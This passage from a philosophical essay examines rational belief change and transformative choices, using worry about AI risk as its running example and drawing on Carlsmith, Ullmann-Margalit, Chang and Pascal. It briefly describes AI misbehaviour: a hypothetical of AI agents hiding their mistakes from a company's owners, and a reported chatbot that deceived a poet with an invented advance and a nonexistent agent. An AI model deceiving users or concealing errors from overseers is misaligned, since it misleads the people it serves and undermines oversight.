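p = 0.5 × [0.6c + p(1 − c)] + 0.5 × 0.02,

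and so p = (0.6c + 0.02) / (1 + c).

| Credence that the worry would come from learning (c) | What Ruth's credence in H should be now (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.31 |

Ruth's friend would put c close to 1, and Owen's sister would put it close to 0. Under the repaired principle, their disagreement about AI becomes a disagreement about what the three months would do to Ruth. Ruth takes a side too if she stays at 0.1, because she is then committed to thinking that her worry, if it came, would result from distortion about five times out of six. She may have grounds for this, but she has probably never considered it. Her friend could also object that the calculation relies on the calm self's judgment without question, when she might have reached 0.02 because she disliked the office.

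Changes of standards are a further problem because they fall outside Briggs's proof, which assumes that Ruth will respond to each piece of evidence as she would today. Suppose the three months only changed how she reads reports of escaped AI agents, so that she came to agree with her colleague Greta that such reports are very surprising if AI is under control. By Ruth's present standards, this would be a failure to conditionalise, and she would have to count the whole difference as distortion, even if Greta's reading was better. Briggs accepts a limit of this kind. The account can treat the university as an education if it makes students sensitive to new evidence, but not if it gives them good reason to doubt conditionalisation itself.

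Elga separates the question of how much to trust an adviser's judgement from the question of what to do with her opinion once that is settled. The first question is nearly the whole problem for someone considering a conversion, but Elga says he has no substantive answer to it because it is a huge question whose answer varies by subject.

### Worrying ahead of time

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, applied this reasoning to his own beliefs in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that many people became more worried about AI each time a company released a better model. That would make sense if the model surprised them, but many already expected AI to improve quickly, and Carlsmith asks why they had not worried in advance.

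He explains this by saying that people judge the future both with their gut and with explicit models, meaning the arguments and probabilities they can write down. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the argument strong, but the danger still didn't feel real. He once asked a colleague how he should picture AI killing everyone, and the colleague said "whirling knives". For years he took his calm gut reaction as a sign that the argument might be missing something.

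He now trusts his gut less on this subject because it has failed to reflect what he already knew. A friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. Some months later he read a paper about 25 AI agents in a simulated town, and he suddenly felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation. He had learned almost nothing, since he had fully expected someone to build such a thing. He compares people who expect powerful AI to young men setting out for a war, who may truthfully say they expect the trenches to be horrible but don't really feel it until they get there.

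Carlsmith gives an example with numbers. Suppose a man thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, then still a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, and he sees it up close, he will put the probability of doom at 50%. If it isn't, he will put it at 10%. His probability now should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

But he can't feel in advance how frightened he would be. He guesses that seeing a scary model would put his probability of doom at 20%, so his probability today is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. He would therefore agree today to sell a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs for $30, on the condition that GPT-6 turns out to be scary. If it does, he will think the ticket is worth $50.

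Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report, he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These figures imply that if such systems were built, the probability of a catastrophe would be only about 8%. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

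### Fear as evidence

Carlsmith raises the objection that your later self may simply be panicking. His example is a person who is afraid of flying and knows that, once she is on the plane, she will feel that it is likely to crash. She shouldn't raise her estimate of the risk, either now or on the plane. Carlsmith says that deciding when to trust your later self is a matter of judgement. In the case of AI, he mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen much more. He also thinks that some things have to be seen up close. A journalist may have the right number of casualties, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means.

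That comparison helps the objector more than Carlsmith seems to notice. The soldier has learned how terrible a death in battle is, but not how many soldiers will die, and the journalist is still the better source on that question. Seeing a danger up close often teaches people how bad it would be without teaching them how likely it is. If Ruth expects to be horrified by what AI agents can do, that may be a reason to care more about the risk without changing her credence. It is a reason to raise her credence only if the experience would also teach her something about how likely the danger is.

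People can also partly trust their later selves. If Carlsmith's imaginary man thought his fear up close was equally likely to be insight or panic, he could set his probability of doom given a scary GPT-6 at 35%, the average of 50% and 20%. His overall probability of doom would then be 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.30, between the two earlier answers.

Carlsmith argues that someone who counts their future alarm as insight must be willing to count their future calm as insight too. He has noticed that people often find a feared technology less frightening once it arrives, partly because they encounter it while their ordinary lives continue. Some of that calm may be mere habit, but he thinks a worried person who expects to feel calmer on encountering the technology should generally be calmer now. He also warns that imagining disaster vividly isn't always healthy.

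### Movement in both directions

Carlsmith explains that a rational person can sometimes predict which way her opinion will move, contrary to what some people conclude from this. Only the average of her possible later levels of confidence, weighted by their probability, has to equal her current one. Suppose a woman is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. She should be 99% confident that she will become more certain. But there is a 1% chance that her confidence will fall to 0, and the likely small rise and the unlikely large fall balance exactly.

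The balance limits the chance anyone can give to a large rise in her credence. If Ruth's credence is p and she has a chance q of ever reaching x times p, then the average of her later credences is at least q × x × p. That average has to equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that she will ever be at 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should give at most a one in ten thousand chance that evidence will ever bring him to 0.2%. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should give herself at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

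Within these limits, a calm person may still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A man in a boat thinks it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill him, so his probability of dying is 8%. After a mile he will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. He therefore thinks it 80% likely that he will see no sign and become more worried, although he also expects to survive. But if he sees no sign, his probability of dying should rise only to 10%, and a jump to 50% would need another explanation. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position, and can expect her worry to grow as the technology arrives.

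Quiet periods should also change people's beliefs, though often only slightly. In Scott Alexander's example from *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike under one theory and no chance under another. Someone who starts with equal credence in both theories and sees three new types delivered without a strike should lower her credence in the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%.

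One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that people should generally expect to move towards the truth. The reader gave the example of a man in a boat who grows more confident with each quiet mile that the river has no waterfall, when there is one at the end. Another reader objected that predictable changes in belief need not be irrational when people are learning about something that itself changes slowly, and cited work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets, where interest-rate forecasts seem to change predictably.

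A third reader applied the balance to changes of mood. Someone who is 20% confident should think she has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and someone who is 30% confident should think she has at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%. So the chance she gives to making that round trip ten times in a row should be less than half a percent. Many people's opinions about AI go up and down like this every few weeks. Carlsmith admits that his do, and repeats Grace's suggestion that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so different considerations seem important on different days.

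He doesn't want people to apply these rules too strictly. A sensible person pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. By the rule about multiples she has made an enormous error, but she just had no precise number in mind. He also warns against using the rules to defend an old estimate. A person who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right should say "oops" and use the new figure, even though her earlier self ought to have thought such a change very unlikely.

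Ruth can use part of Carlsmith's method without trusting a future self with different standards. She can imagine possible evidence and ask what she would make of it today. Suppose she imagines AI agents running a large company within two years and hiding their mistakes from its owners. If that would bring her credence to 0.3, and she thinks it has an even chance of happening, her credence should already be at least 0.15, even if it would otherwise fall to 0. Owen can ask which results would reassure him. Carlsmith once overheard a worried person say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. If no result could lower Owen's credence, by the same arithmetic he should not expect any result to raise it.

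## Opting, converting and drifting into a new life

Ruth and Owen can do calculations like these only if they notice they have something to decide. Many people enter a new way of life without noticing, and others feel they never had an alternative. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished these cases from deliberate choice in *Big Decisions* (2006), eight years before Paul's book on transformative experience.

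Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. The usual theory of rational choice suits medium-sized decisions, such as which car to buy, but she thinks very small and very big decisions may need separate treatment.

### Three ways into a new life

"Opting" is her word for a big decision that a person faces as a choice. It has four marks:

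- It transforms the person's core beliefs and desires, so that she becomes in some sense a different person.
- She can't revoke it.
- She knows all this when she decides.
- The life she turned down still matters to her and casts what Ullmann-Margalit calls "a lingering shadow".

Her example is a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become the "boring type" after having them. He eventually had a child and became as boring as they were, but he was happy. Before the birth he didn't want a boring parent's preferences, but afterwards he had them and approved of having them.

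A convert changes just as deeply but doesn't experience the change as a choice between two lives that are both open to her. Following William James, Ullmann-Margalit extends the word beyond religious converts to people who lose their faith and people taken over by love, ambition or patriotism. She also includes people who joined or left the communist movement, and cites the memoirs of Whittaker Chambers and Arthur Koestler, who did both.

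Someone who drifts takes one ordinary step after another, without realising that they commit her to a new life. Love often develops this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who smile at each other, then have coffee, then dinner. No single step transforms either of them, but decades later they share a life that neither could have imagined when they met.

### Why opting seems to lack a rational basis

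*Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) examines two of Ullmann-Margalit's arguments that people cannot opt rationally. The first is the problem of changing values, which Paul also raises. When considering whether the man who feared becoming boring opted rightly, Ullmann-Margalit asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" The decision "straddles" two personalities, and he would get a different answer from each.

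Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks that ordinary decision theory can answer this. By default, a person should choose by her present preferences, after considering what she expects to prefer later. If the man learns that he would probably be happy as a father, he may come to want a child now, or he may object to that kind of happiness even more strongly. Either way, he can act on the resulting preference. This gives him an answer, but it lets his present self decide how much weight his future self gets, and Pettigrew could not fix that weight either.

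The second argument extends Ruth's difficulty about standards to all fundamental values. People can't justify the framework their reasons depend on, just as a mathematician can't prove the axioms all her proofs start from. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons".

Ben-Menahem replies that nobody's beliefs form a system of axioms and theorems. People can't even list all their beliefs, and they often discover that a commitment they considered fundamental was superficial. Even axioms are open to doubt if they lead to a plainly false conclusion. People who become disillusioned with communism, or with life on a kibbutz, usually question its principles only after seeing what those principles have led to. This is a good answer to the second argument, but it doesn't help the man who feared fatherhood, because he and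 his later self would judge the same consequences differently.

Opting also differs from what Ullmann-Margalit calls "picking". A shopper who faces identical boxes of corn flakes would be foolish to deliberate about which one to take (Oxford University Press, 2021). In a 1977 paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argued that picking can be rational even when the options differ. A person who knows there is treasure behind one of two identical doors should just open one, and a traveller who wants to save time may book any decent hotel without comparing them all. In these cases, people either have no reason to prefer one option or have a good reason not to look for one, whereas the man who feared fatherhood had strong reasons on both sides.

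Chang describes a test which shows that such options are not simply equal in value. If two boxes of corn flakes are equally good and one comes with a free spoon, the shopper should take that one. But if someone is torn over having a child and her parents offer to pay for a part-time nanny, she may well remain just as torn. Tossing a coin would therefore be an odd way for her to decide, though she may learn something from it. Ullmann-Margalit quotes a poem by Piet Hein in which a person who can't make up his mind spins a penny and realises, while it is in the air, which result he is hoping for. She also tells of an academic, Phoebe Ellsworth, who was listing the pluses and minuses of a job offer and became annoyed that the list was "not coming out right". Both people had a preference that deliberation hadn't revealed, but it was still only their present self's preference.

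### Smaller steps

Ullmann-Margalit doubts that people can opt rationally, but she thinks they can do it reasonably, for example by breaking the decision into smaller ones. *Second-Order Decisions*, a paper she wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses small, reversible steps as an alternative to firm rules such as never drinking before dinner.

Suppose that Clara is thinking of becoming a nun. By her present values, there is an even chance that the life would be worth 10 to her and an even chance that it would be worth −10. Her life now is worth 2. Entering for good has an expected value of 0, so she shouldn't do it. But suppose she can spend a trial year in the convent, at a cost of 1, and learn which value is correct before she decides. The trial is worth

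0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 5,

because she can go home if the life turns out badly. Catholic orders offer something similar, since they require a novitiate and temporary vows before permanent ones.

The calculation assumes that Clara will still be able to tell a good life from a bad one after a year in the convent. If the year would make her want to stay in either case, it is worth only 0 − 1 = −1 by her present values, which is worse than entering at once. If c is the chance that her judgement survives, the trial is worth

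5c − (1 − c) = 6c − 1,

which is more than 2 only if c is above one half. A small step is therefore a good idea only if she will still be able to judge when it is time to go back. She may also become less free to leave as the year goes on, if she gives up her flat and her old friends stop calling.

### Whether small steps can add up to a rational change

A person can have a good reason for each small step toward a new life, even when they would have no good reason to leap into it. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, recalls hating every moment of running but liking the fresh air, the challenge and the chance to clear his mind. With practice, running became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as control over his own fatigue. Because he had enough reason to run at the start and more later, he was never irrational, even though he came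 to love something he had detested.

In a larger example from Ben-Menahem, a man who enjoys meat learns how much environmental damage cattle farming does and becomes a vegetarian. He grew up in a religion that demands animal sacrifices, and as a vegetarian he decides to leave it. Neither of these steps is irrational.

This man could probably have made both changes in one evening if someone had explained the whole argument to him, because he judged each step by things he already cared about. In a case like his, changing in small steps is rational, but changing all at once would be too. Katsafanas, by contrast, needed the small steps because he could learn what running was like only by doing it. The difficult cases are those in which each step also changes the standard the person uses to judge the next one.

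Suppose Viktor can choose among eleven newspapers, numbered from 0, the most moderate, to 10, the most extreme. Whichever he reads, he comes to want the next more extreme one, and the further a paper is from that ideal, the more he dislikes it. If he reads paper k, paper n is worth −(n − k − 1)² to him. While he reads paper 0, it is worth −1 to him, paper 1 is worth 0 and paper 10 is worth −81. He therefore switches to paper 1, his taste shifts, and he now likes paper 2 best. After ten switches he is reading paper 10. Each switch was the best choice by his tastes at the time, but the result would have horrified him when he was reading paper 0.

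Chang objects to judging an action's rationality only by the values a person holds when she acts. By that measure, someone could rationally wreck all her other projects as long as she favoured doing so at the time. If Viktor had foreseen where the papers would lead him, he would have compared −1 with −81 and refused the first switch.

A child who begins with picture books and ends with *War and Peace* could produce the same numbers, so the pattern doesn't show that Viktor's judgement has got worse. Still, it shows that a series of individually rational steps need not be rational as a whole. Small steps are safer than a leap only for someone who considers where they are leading, which people who drift don't do.

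### Learning to value something

Callard, who criticised Paul's appeal to revelation, thinks the idea of deciding to be transformed is a mistake. She describes transformation as a long activity, whereas other philosophers, according to *Aspiration*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her 2018 book of that name, assume that people deliberate, decide to change, and then let the change unfold by itself. Prospective parents, for example, watch other people's children, fantasise, and read about parenthood. They may at some point say "let's go for it", but by then they are already partway through the change.

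Callard defines aspiration as the rational process by which people work to care about something new. Suppose two students take the same music course. Both want a good grade, but one also wants to learn to love music, even though she can't yet say what is so good about it. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Callard says this student acts on a "proleptic" reason, a provisional one that appeals both to who she is now (someone who likes chocolate and good grades) and to who she is trying to become. The student knows that her idea of music's value is incomplete, and she is listening partly to improve it.

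Katsafanas's main objection is that aspiration requires no special kind of reason. The student can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects love it and that she wants to know why. These are ordinary reasons, and they can grow stronger as she learns, just like his own reasons for running did. He seems to be right, but Callard's description of the process is still useful because it explains how someone can work towards a value before fully understanding it.

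It is less clear how an aspirant can tell whether she is making progress. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, points out that someone trying to enjoy yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Callard also holds that people can aspire only to something good. On her view, a would-be gangster may be ambitious but isn't aspiring, because being a gangster has no value for him to discover. So if Ruth spent a year learning to see AI as her friend sees it, she would be aspiring only if that outlook had value for her to discover, though the process would feel much the same to her either way.

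### Creating a reason by committing

Chang thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to what happens after a choice, such as the baby's arrival, and too little to the choice itself. Suppose that a woman's reasons for and against having a child are "on a par", meaning that she can compare the two lives, but neither is better and they aren't equally good, as her reaction to the offer of a nanny showed. The reasons that the world gives her don't settle the choice. Chang argues that she can then commit herself to something about one of the lives, such as the bond between parent and child, and that the commitment creates a new reason to choose it, so that she may now have most reason to have a child. On Chang's account, the woman partly decides who she will be, whereas Paul would have her choose in order to discover who she will become.

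One objection is that people could then justify anything. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar complaint about another theory, on which a Mafioso could give himself a reason to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps just by willing it. Chang answers that commitments count only when the given reasons don't settle the choice. The Mafioso has much better reasons not to shoot, so his commitment can't justify shooting.

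This rules out the worst cases, but a problem remains in the cases it permits. Before the woman commits, nothing favours committing to parenthood over committing to freedom, and she would have been equally justified if she had committed to freedom. Chang distinguishes commitment from "plumping", or selecting an option arbitrarily, because someone who commits puts her whole self behind the option. That may explain why the woman has a reason to be loyal to her choice afterwards, but not why she should have made it.

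If working on malaria and working on AI safety were on a par for Ruth, she could choose between them by committing to one. As with Callahan's proposal, that couldn't settle how dangerous AI is.

### Entering and leaving a worldview

People can enter a political worldview in any of Ullmann-Margalit's three ways. A teacher in the 1930s would have opted for communism if she joined the party knowing that it would change her and that she would lose her job, and often thought afterwards of the classroom she had left. Her brother might have converted after a week of reading Marx, when every strike and bank failure suddenly seemed to fit together. Their neighbour might have drifted into it by helping with a rent strike, selling the party's newspaper as a favour to a friend, and realising three years later that everyone he trusted was a member.

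People leave in similar ways, and one way can turn into another. Ben-Menahem describes a teenager who sees her mother secretly eating on a holy fast day. This may start her thinking, and she may end up leaving for good reasons, even though what she saw isn't an argument against their religion. Most conversions are gradual, as De Cruz noted. Williams (2020), in *Reconceptualising Conversion*, blames William James and American Protestantism for the common image of conversion as a single dramatic event. Williams argues that converts may begin to talk like believers before they believe, and that this talk, along with ritual and a sense of belonging, helps form the belief. Someone who remembers a sudden conversion may therefore have been drifting towards it for a long time.

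Ruth would opt for work on AI risk if she resigned from the malaria charity expecting the new job to change her standards, and kept thinking about the children she might have helped. She would convert if, after one demonstration of an AI agent, she could see malaria only as a distraction. She would drift if she edited a report for her friend, attended a weekend workshop because he was going, and then accepted a six-month contract because it paid well. Owen could drift out of AI safety just as easily by taking a break from the forums and doing some consulting for the bank.

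Real cases are usually mixed. Bengio's visceral reaction to ChatGPT resembles a conversion, but he then spent months thinking about it and published his reasons. A person who drifted has probably never compared her new outlook with her old one, so she has more to check. Before each step, Ruth could write down what she believes about AI and what would make her turn back. Later, she could see whether she had learned something or had only become used to the company.

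### The illusion of opting

Sometimes a person believes she is opting when she isn't. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems make this more common because they can help shape which futures a person sees as desirable and realistic before she chooses between them. She may compare several careers that a chatbot has ranked and freely accept one without asking why these were the options or what counted as success. She appears to have opted, but she has drifted or converted. More options wouldn't help if the same system had framed them all.

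Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, told him it had negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who didn't exist. He later took over five hundred printed pages of their conversations to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou. This is mainly a case of deception, which we can describe without a new concept. Ji's other example, in which nobody lies, is more useful. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the degree was supposed to lead to, so the student's future is less settled than it looks.

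Ji recommends that AI systems admit what they can't predict about a person's future and consider how much room for error the person has, and that institutions help people return to paths that bad advice closed off. The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often the illusion occurs. It also treats converting as a form of coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit uses the term more broadly to include people like Koestler, whom nobody forced to become a communist.

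Its main addition to her account is that awareness, one of her marks of opting, can be mistaken. A person may know that she is making a big decision without knowing who or what narrowed her options. Ruth's friend could do the same without a chatbot by choosing everything she reads, though she at least knows which answer he prefers.

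## Pascal's advice to acquire belief through practice

Some people drift into a new worldview without planning to, and in the seventeenth century the French mathematician Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers to do something similar on purpose. The advice follows his wager in the *Pensées*, his unfinished collection of notes. In the wager, he argues that reason can't settle whether God exists, but that everyone should bet that he does.

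In W. F. Trotter's translation (Project Gutenberg), the listener accepts the argument but says that he is "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal replies that the obstacle is his passions, and that he should weaken them instead of looking for proofs. He advises the listener to copy people who were once in his position and began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal says this will "naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness", and the listener answers, "But this is what I am afraid of."

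Ruth has the same fear about spending three months at her friend's organisation. Pascal answers by asking what the listener has to lose, which is a poor reply if the listener might lose the ability to judge whether the bet was a good one. The original French is even blunter than the translation, and literally means that the practice "will make you a beast", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*.

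### The bet

The main version of the wager fits in a small table, in which *a*, *b* and *c* can be any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | *a* |
| Bet against God | *b* | *c* |

If p is the probability that God exists, betting on God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × *a*, which is infinite for any p above 0. Betting against God has only a finite expected utility. The listener therefore has a practical reason to become a believer, although he has learned nothing that makes God's existence more likely.

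The philosopher Denis Diderot objected to the wager by remarking that an imam could reason in the same way. His objection also applies to the advice about masses, since prayers in a mosque would presumably produce belief as well as holy water does. Pascal comes close to admitting this in another note, where he writes that custom makes people Christians, Turks, heathens and soldiers.

The wager gives people less reason to adopt beliefs about AI than it may seem to. Pascal's reward depends on belief, but if Ruth's work made a catastrophe less likely, it would do so whether her credence was 0.1 or 0.6. Someone who thinks the stakes are enormous has a reason to act at her present credence. She has a practical reason to raise it only if she would otherwise do less work.

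### Why the listener can't just decide

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that the listener's inability isn't a personal weakness. People can't blush at will, but only because of how their bodies happen to work. Williams thought that believing at will was impossible in principle. The course notes Harvard University's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) find two arguments in one paragraph of his. The simpler one is that a person would have to set out to acquire a belief whether or not it was true. It is hard to see how he could regard the result as a belief, since believing something means taking it to be true. The other argument is about what happens afterwards:

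1. Someone who could believe at will would be able to know that he could.
2. He would therefore sometimes be able to recognise that he had acquired a particular belief in this way, and still held it on that basis.
3. He would then know that he had acquired it without regard to its truth.
4. Nobody can knowingly hold a belief on those terms.

One doubt about the second step is that people know they forget things, even though they can't know which particular fact they have forgotten while they still can't recall it. Williams could reply that people don't forget on purpose.

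A better objection is that people might be able to choose a belief, but only when the evidence is evenly balanced, as Pascal thinks it is about God. But suppose a detective thinks the butler and the gardener are equally likely to be guilty, and decides to investigate the butler. If someone offered her a bet on the gardener at slightly better than even odds, she should still take it, so she seems to have chosen a plan rather than a belief.

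Pascal can accept all this, because he recommends a roundabout method, much as a person who can't blush at will can still blush by walking into an embarrassing situation. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi calls such methods "manipulative control", and going to mass can be counted among them, along with hypnosis. She also points out that an action, such as cooking dinner, can take many steps and still be voluntary. If acquiring faith by going to mass is voluntary in this way, the listener would be at least partly responsible for that faith.

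Schwenkler borrows another of her terms, "managerial control", for choices about what to read, what to study and whom to talk to. One of his examples is turning on a sports programme to find out who won a basketball game, which is harmless because the programme will report whichever team won. Pascal's listener, by contrast, goes to mass because he expects it to lead him to one particular answer. Ruth would be like the basketball fan if she joined a reading group to find out whether the arguments were any good. Owen would be more like Pascal's listener if he returned to the bank because nobody there worries about AI.

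The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that anyone who followed Pascal's advice would do violence to his own reason. Davis's *Pascal on Self-Caused Belief* defends the advice when five conditions are met: reason can't settle the question, the person badly wants to believe, she has a practical reason to believe, she acts as if she believed, and she can't avoid the choice. Davis argues that someone who remains undecided about God loses the same prize as an atheist, so in practice she can't suspend judgement, and nobody has a duty to do what they can't. But this shows only that she must either go to mass or stay away, and she can do either while remaining undecided, as Pascal's listener was at the start.

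Davis has a better answer to the charge of hypocrisy. A sceptic can go to mass and tell anyone who asks that she doesn't believe but hopes to learn how. Davis also says she can keep an open mind about new evidence. However, his list of things she might do includes never questioning the religion's central claims, and it is hard to see how she could do both.

### Remembering why one began

Jon Elster, who wrote about self-control and irrationality, thought that a plan to acquire belief through practice could succeed only if the person forgot about the plan. He held that nobody can believe something while also believing that the belief came from a decision to believe it. Davis illustrates why this is plausible with a man called Jones, who has practised his way into faith but keeps thinking that he believes only because he hypnotised himself. Davis says Pascal must have hoped that such people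 would later have religious experiences that gave them better grounds for their belief.

J. Thomas Cook, in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, answers Elster with a story. Nick is an ambitious biology student at a small fundamentalist college. He believes that God created each kind of living thing, and that scripture, read literally, settles disputed questions. He also knows that he won't get far as a biologist with these beliefs, and he doesn't want to spend his life pretending. So he decides to believe in evolution, and goes to Harvard for his doctorate. He expects that the prestige of his teachers, the company of other students and the daily need to use evolutionary theory in class will change his mind.

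Six years later Nick accepts the theory. He remembers the whole plan and smiles at the "benighted bumpkin" who thought he needed a plan to believe something so obvious. The memory doesn't embarrass him, because his standards of evidence changed along with his belief. Before Harvard, he would have attributed his future belief to social pressure, and now he attributes his old belief to it.

Elster seems to be right about people like Jones, whose standards stay the same, and Cook about people like Nick. Nick would also have seen a lot of evidence for evolution at Harvard, so his new belief doesn't rest only on pressure. But Cook thinks an evolutionary biologist with a strong enough motive could become a creationist by the same method, and that biologist would presumably also smile at his former self.

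Nick's story shows a weakness in Ruth's precaution of writing down her beliefs before each step. If she changed as he did, she would read the notes and pity the woman who wrote them. A record of dated predictions would serve her better. The story is more encouraging for Owen, if he only wants to feel calm. He could remember that he went back to the bank to stop worrying, and still not worry.

### Who collects the winnings

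Chan's objection to the wager in *Transformed By Faith* (2019) applies even if practice does produce faith. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, faith would turn the unbeliever into a different person, so the believer's infinite happiness wouldn't benefit him, and the wager would lose much of its appeal to self-interest. On Chan's view, the same human being would still exist, but with a different "practical identity", which includes core preferences, goals and ways of dealing with the world. Chan thinks this is the identity that matters to self-interest.

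Chan's objection is stronger against a finite prize than an infinite one. Suppose the listener cares about the believer's happiness only a hundredth as much as his own. A hundredth of an infinite prize is still infinite, so he should still bet. The objection therefore works only if he gives the believer's happiness no weight at all, or if Chan rejects infinite values altogether. If faith instead offered only comfort worth 10, and the listener valued that comfort a third as much as his own, it would be worth about 3.3 to him, which might not outweigh having to spend Sunday mornings at church.

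The objection also does not remove the penalty for betting wrongly, which some readers of Pascal take to be hell. An unbeliever who never converts would suffer that penalty with his practical identity intact, so he has an ordinary selfish reason to avoid it.

A person who changes deeply can still be the one who benefits. A man who stops drinking may end up with new friends, new goals and a different temper, but few people would say that his sobriety benefits a different person. This may be partly because he wanted to change. According to the Encyclopedia, Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels found that people see changes as more drastic when they are unwanted or for the worse. This is evidence about how people judge identity, and those judgments could be mistaken, but a person's self-interest may depend partly on whom he can regard as himself.

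Pascal's listener would like to believe. Davis quotes an early editors' note saying that this part of the *Pensées* was mostly for people undecided between faith and atheism. Such a person can see the believer as someone he hopes to become. Chan's objection is much more persuasive when applied to a contented atheist who would be appalled to end up attending mass.

### What practice does to people

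Unbelievers told Pascal that they would give up their pleasures if they had faith. He replied that they would soon have faith if they gave up their pleasures, and invited them to test this. He thought that proofs convince only the mind, while custom works on the "automaton", the part of a person that runs on habit. For example, he noted, everyone expects that there will be a tomorrow, although nobody has proved it.

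The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied this kind of change among people who practised magic in London in the 1980s. According to Kirkus Reviews, she joined a coven called the Glittering Sword and a magical fraternity called the Hornsey Group. International Times' *Persuasions of the Witch’s Craft by Tania Lurhmann* reports that she spent almost every night for fourteen months with magicians. Many of the magicians were educated, middle-class people who had once been sceptical.

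Luhrmann called what happened to them "interpretive drift", a gradual shift from one way of explaining events to another. For example, a newcomer might perform a ritual to find a job, then notice a stranger on the bus reading about the firm she had applied to, which she would have missed a year earlier. As she practises, she gets better at spotting such patterns and treats more kinds of event as significant. Each pattern seems to her to be further evidence that magic works, though no one has given her a new argument for it.

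Practice doesn't convert everyone. Luhrmann took part in the rituals but kept some critical distance and never became a believer, according to Strange History (2015). Davis's advice was inspired by a student who longed for his parents' faith and, as far as Davis knew, never found it. *Reversing Pascal* questions whether everyone who lives religiously believes, or believes strongly, and warns that religious practice increases the risk of self-deception. Pascal knew of this danger too, and wrote that people think they are converted as soon as they think of converting.

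Luhrmann spent two years in American charismatic churches, going to services, conferences and a weekly house group, as Jack Williams describes in his thesis on conversion. In Big Questions Online's *What Happens When We Pray?*, she writes that newcomers usually said God didn't speak to them. After some months, some reported that they could recognise his voice as they would their mother's on the phone. Fieldwork can't easily show whether such changes come from practice or from the kind of people who take it up. Luhrmann later avoided this problem by running an experiment.

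To find out whether prayer caused such changes, Luhrmann randomly assigned more than a hundred people to a month of either imaginative prayer or lectures on the gospels. Luhrmann and Morgain (2012) report in *Prayer as Inner Sense Cultivation* that the people who had prayed were more likely to report vivid mental images and unusual sensory and spiritual experiences. According to the summary of Luhrmann's research grant on Grantome, imaginative prayer also seemed to improve people's ability to attend to images they had seen, so they weren't just repeating pious phrases. Because both groups had spent the month on Christian material, the difference probably came from exercising the imagination.

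The trial supports part of Pascal's claim, that practice can change what people experience, but it didn't test whether those experiences then changed their beliefs. The evidence from the churchgoers suggests that such experiences might, although those people had chosen to join.

The trial also can't show whether anyone was listening to the prayers. A believer can say that the training taught people to notice God, much as a birdwatcher learns to pick out a warbler that other people don't hear. This is the best case for treating practice as a source of evidence. Sometimes training is the only way to perceive something, and an outsider who refuses it can't fairly object that he hears nothing. But someone who doubts the birdwatcher can catch the bird, whereas nobody has a similar way to check God's voice. Blanchard and Paul's sceptic can also use the trial to support a rival explanation, that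 exercises in imagination may be enough to produce a vivid sense of God's presence.

*Pascal's Challenge* avoids this difficulty by treating the wager as rhetoric. On this reading, Pascal only wanted his gambling friends to take a serious and hopeful look at the evidence for Christianity, and nobody can reasonably object to that. Pascal's defenders need some evidence that the practice doesn't produce, but this reading doesn't explain why he told the listener to rely less on proofs and more on practices such as taking holy water.

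### Circles that share a view of AI

Ruth could undergo interpretive drift in an office job. Suppose she sorts reports of AI failures at her friend's organisation under headings such as "deception" and "power-seeking". In the first week she has to look up the definitions. By the tenth week, when she reads that a chatbot has invented a reference, she thinks of deception before she thinks of a mistake.

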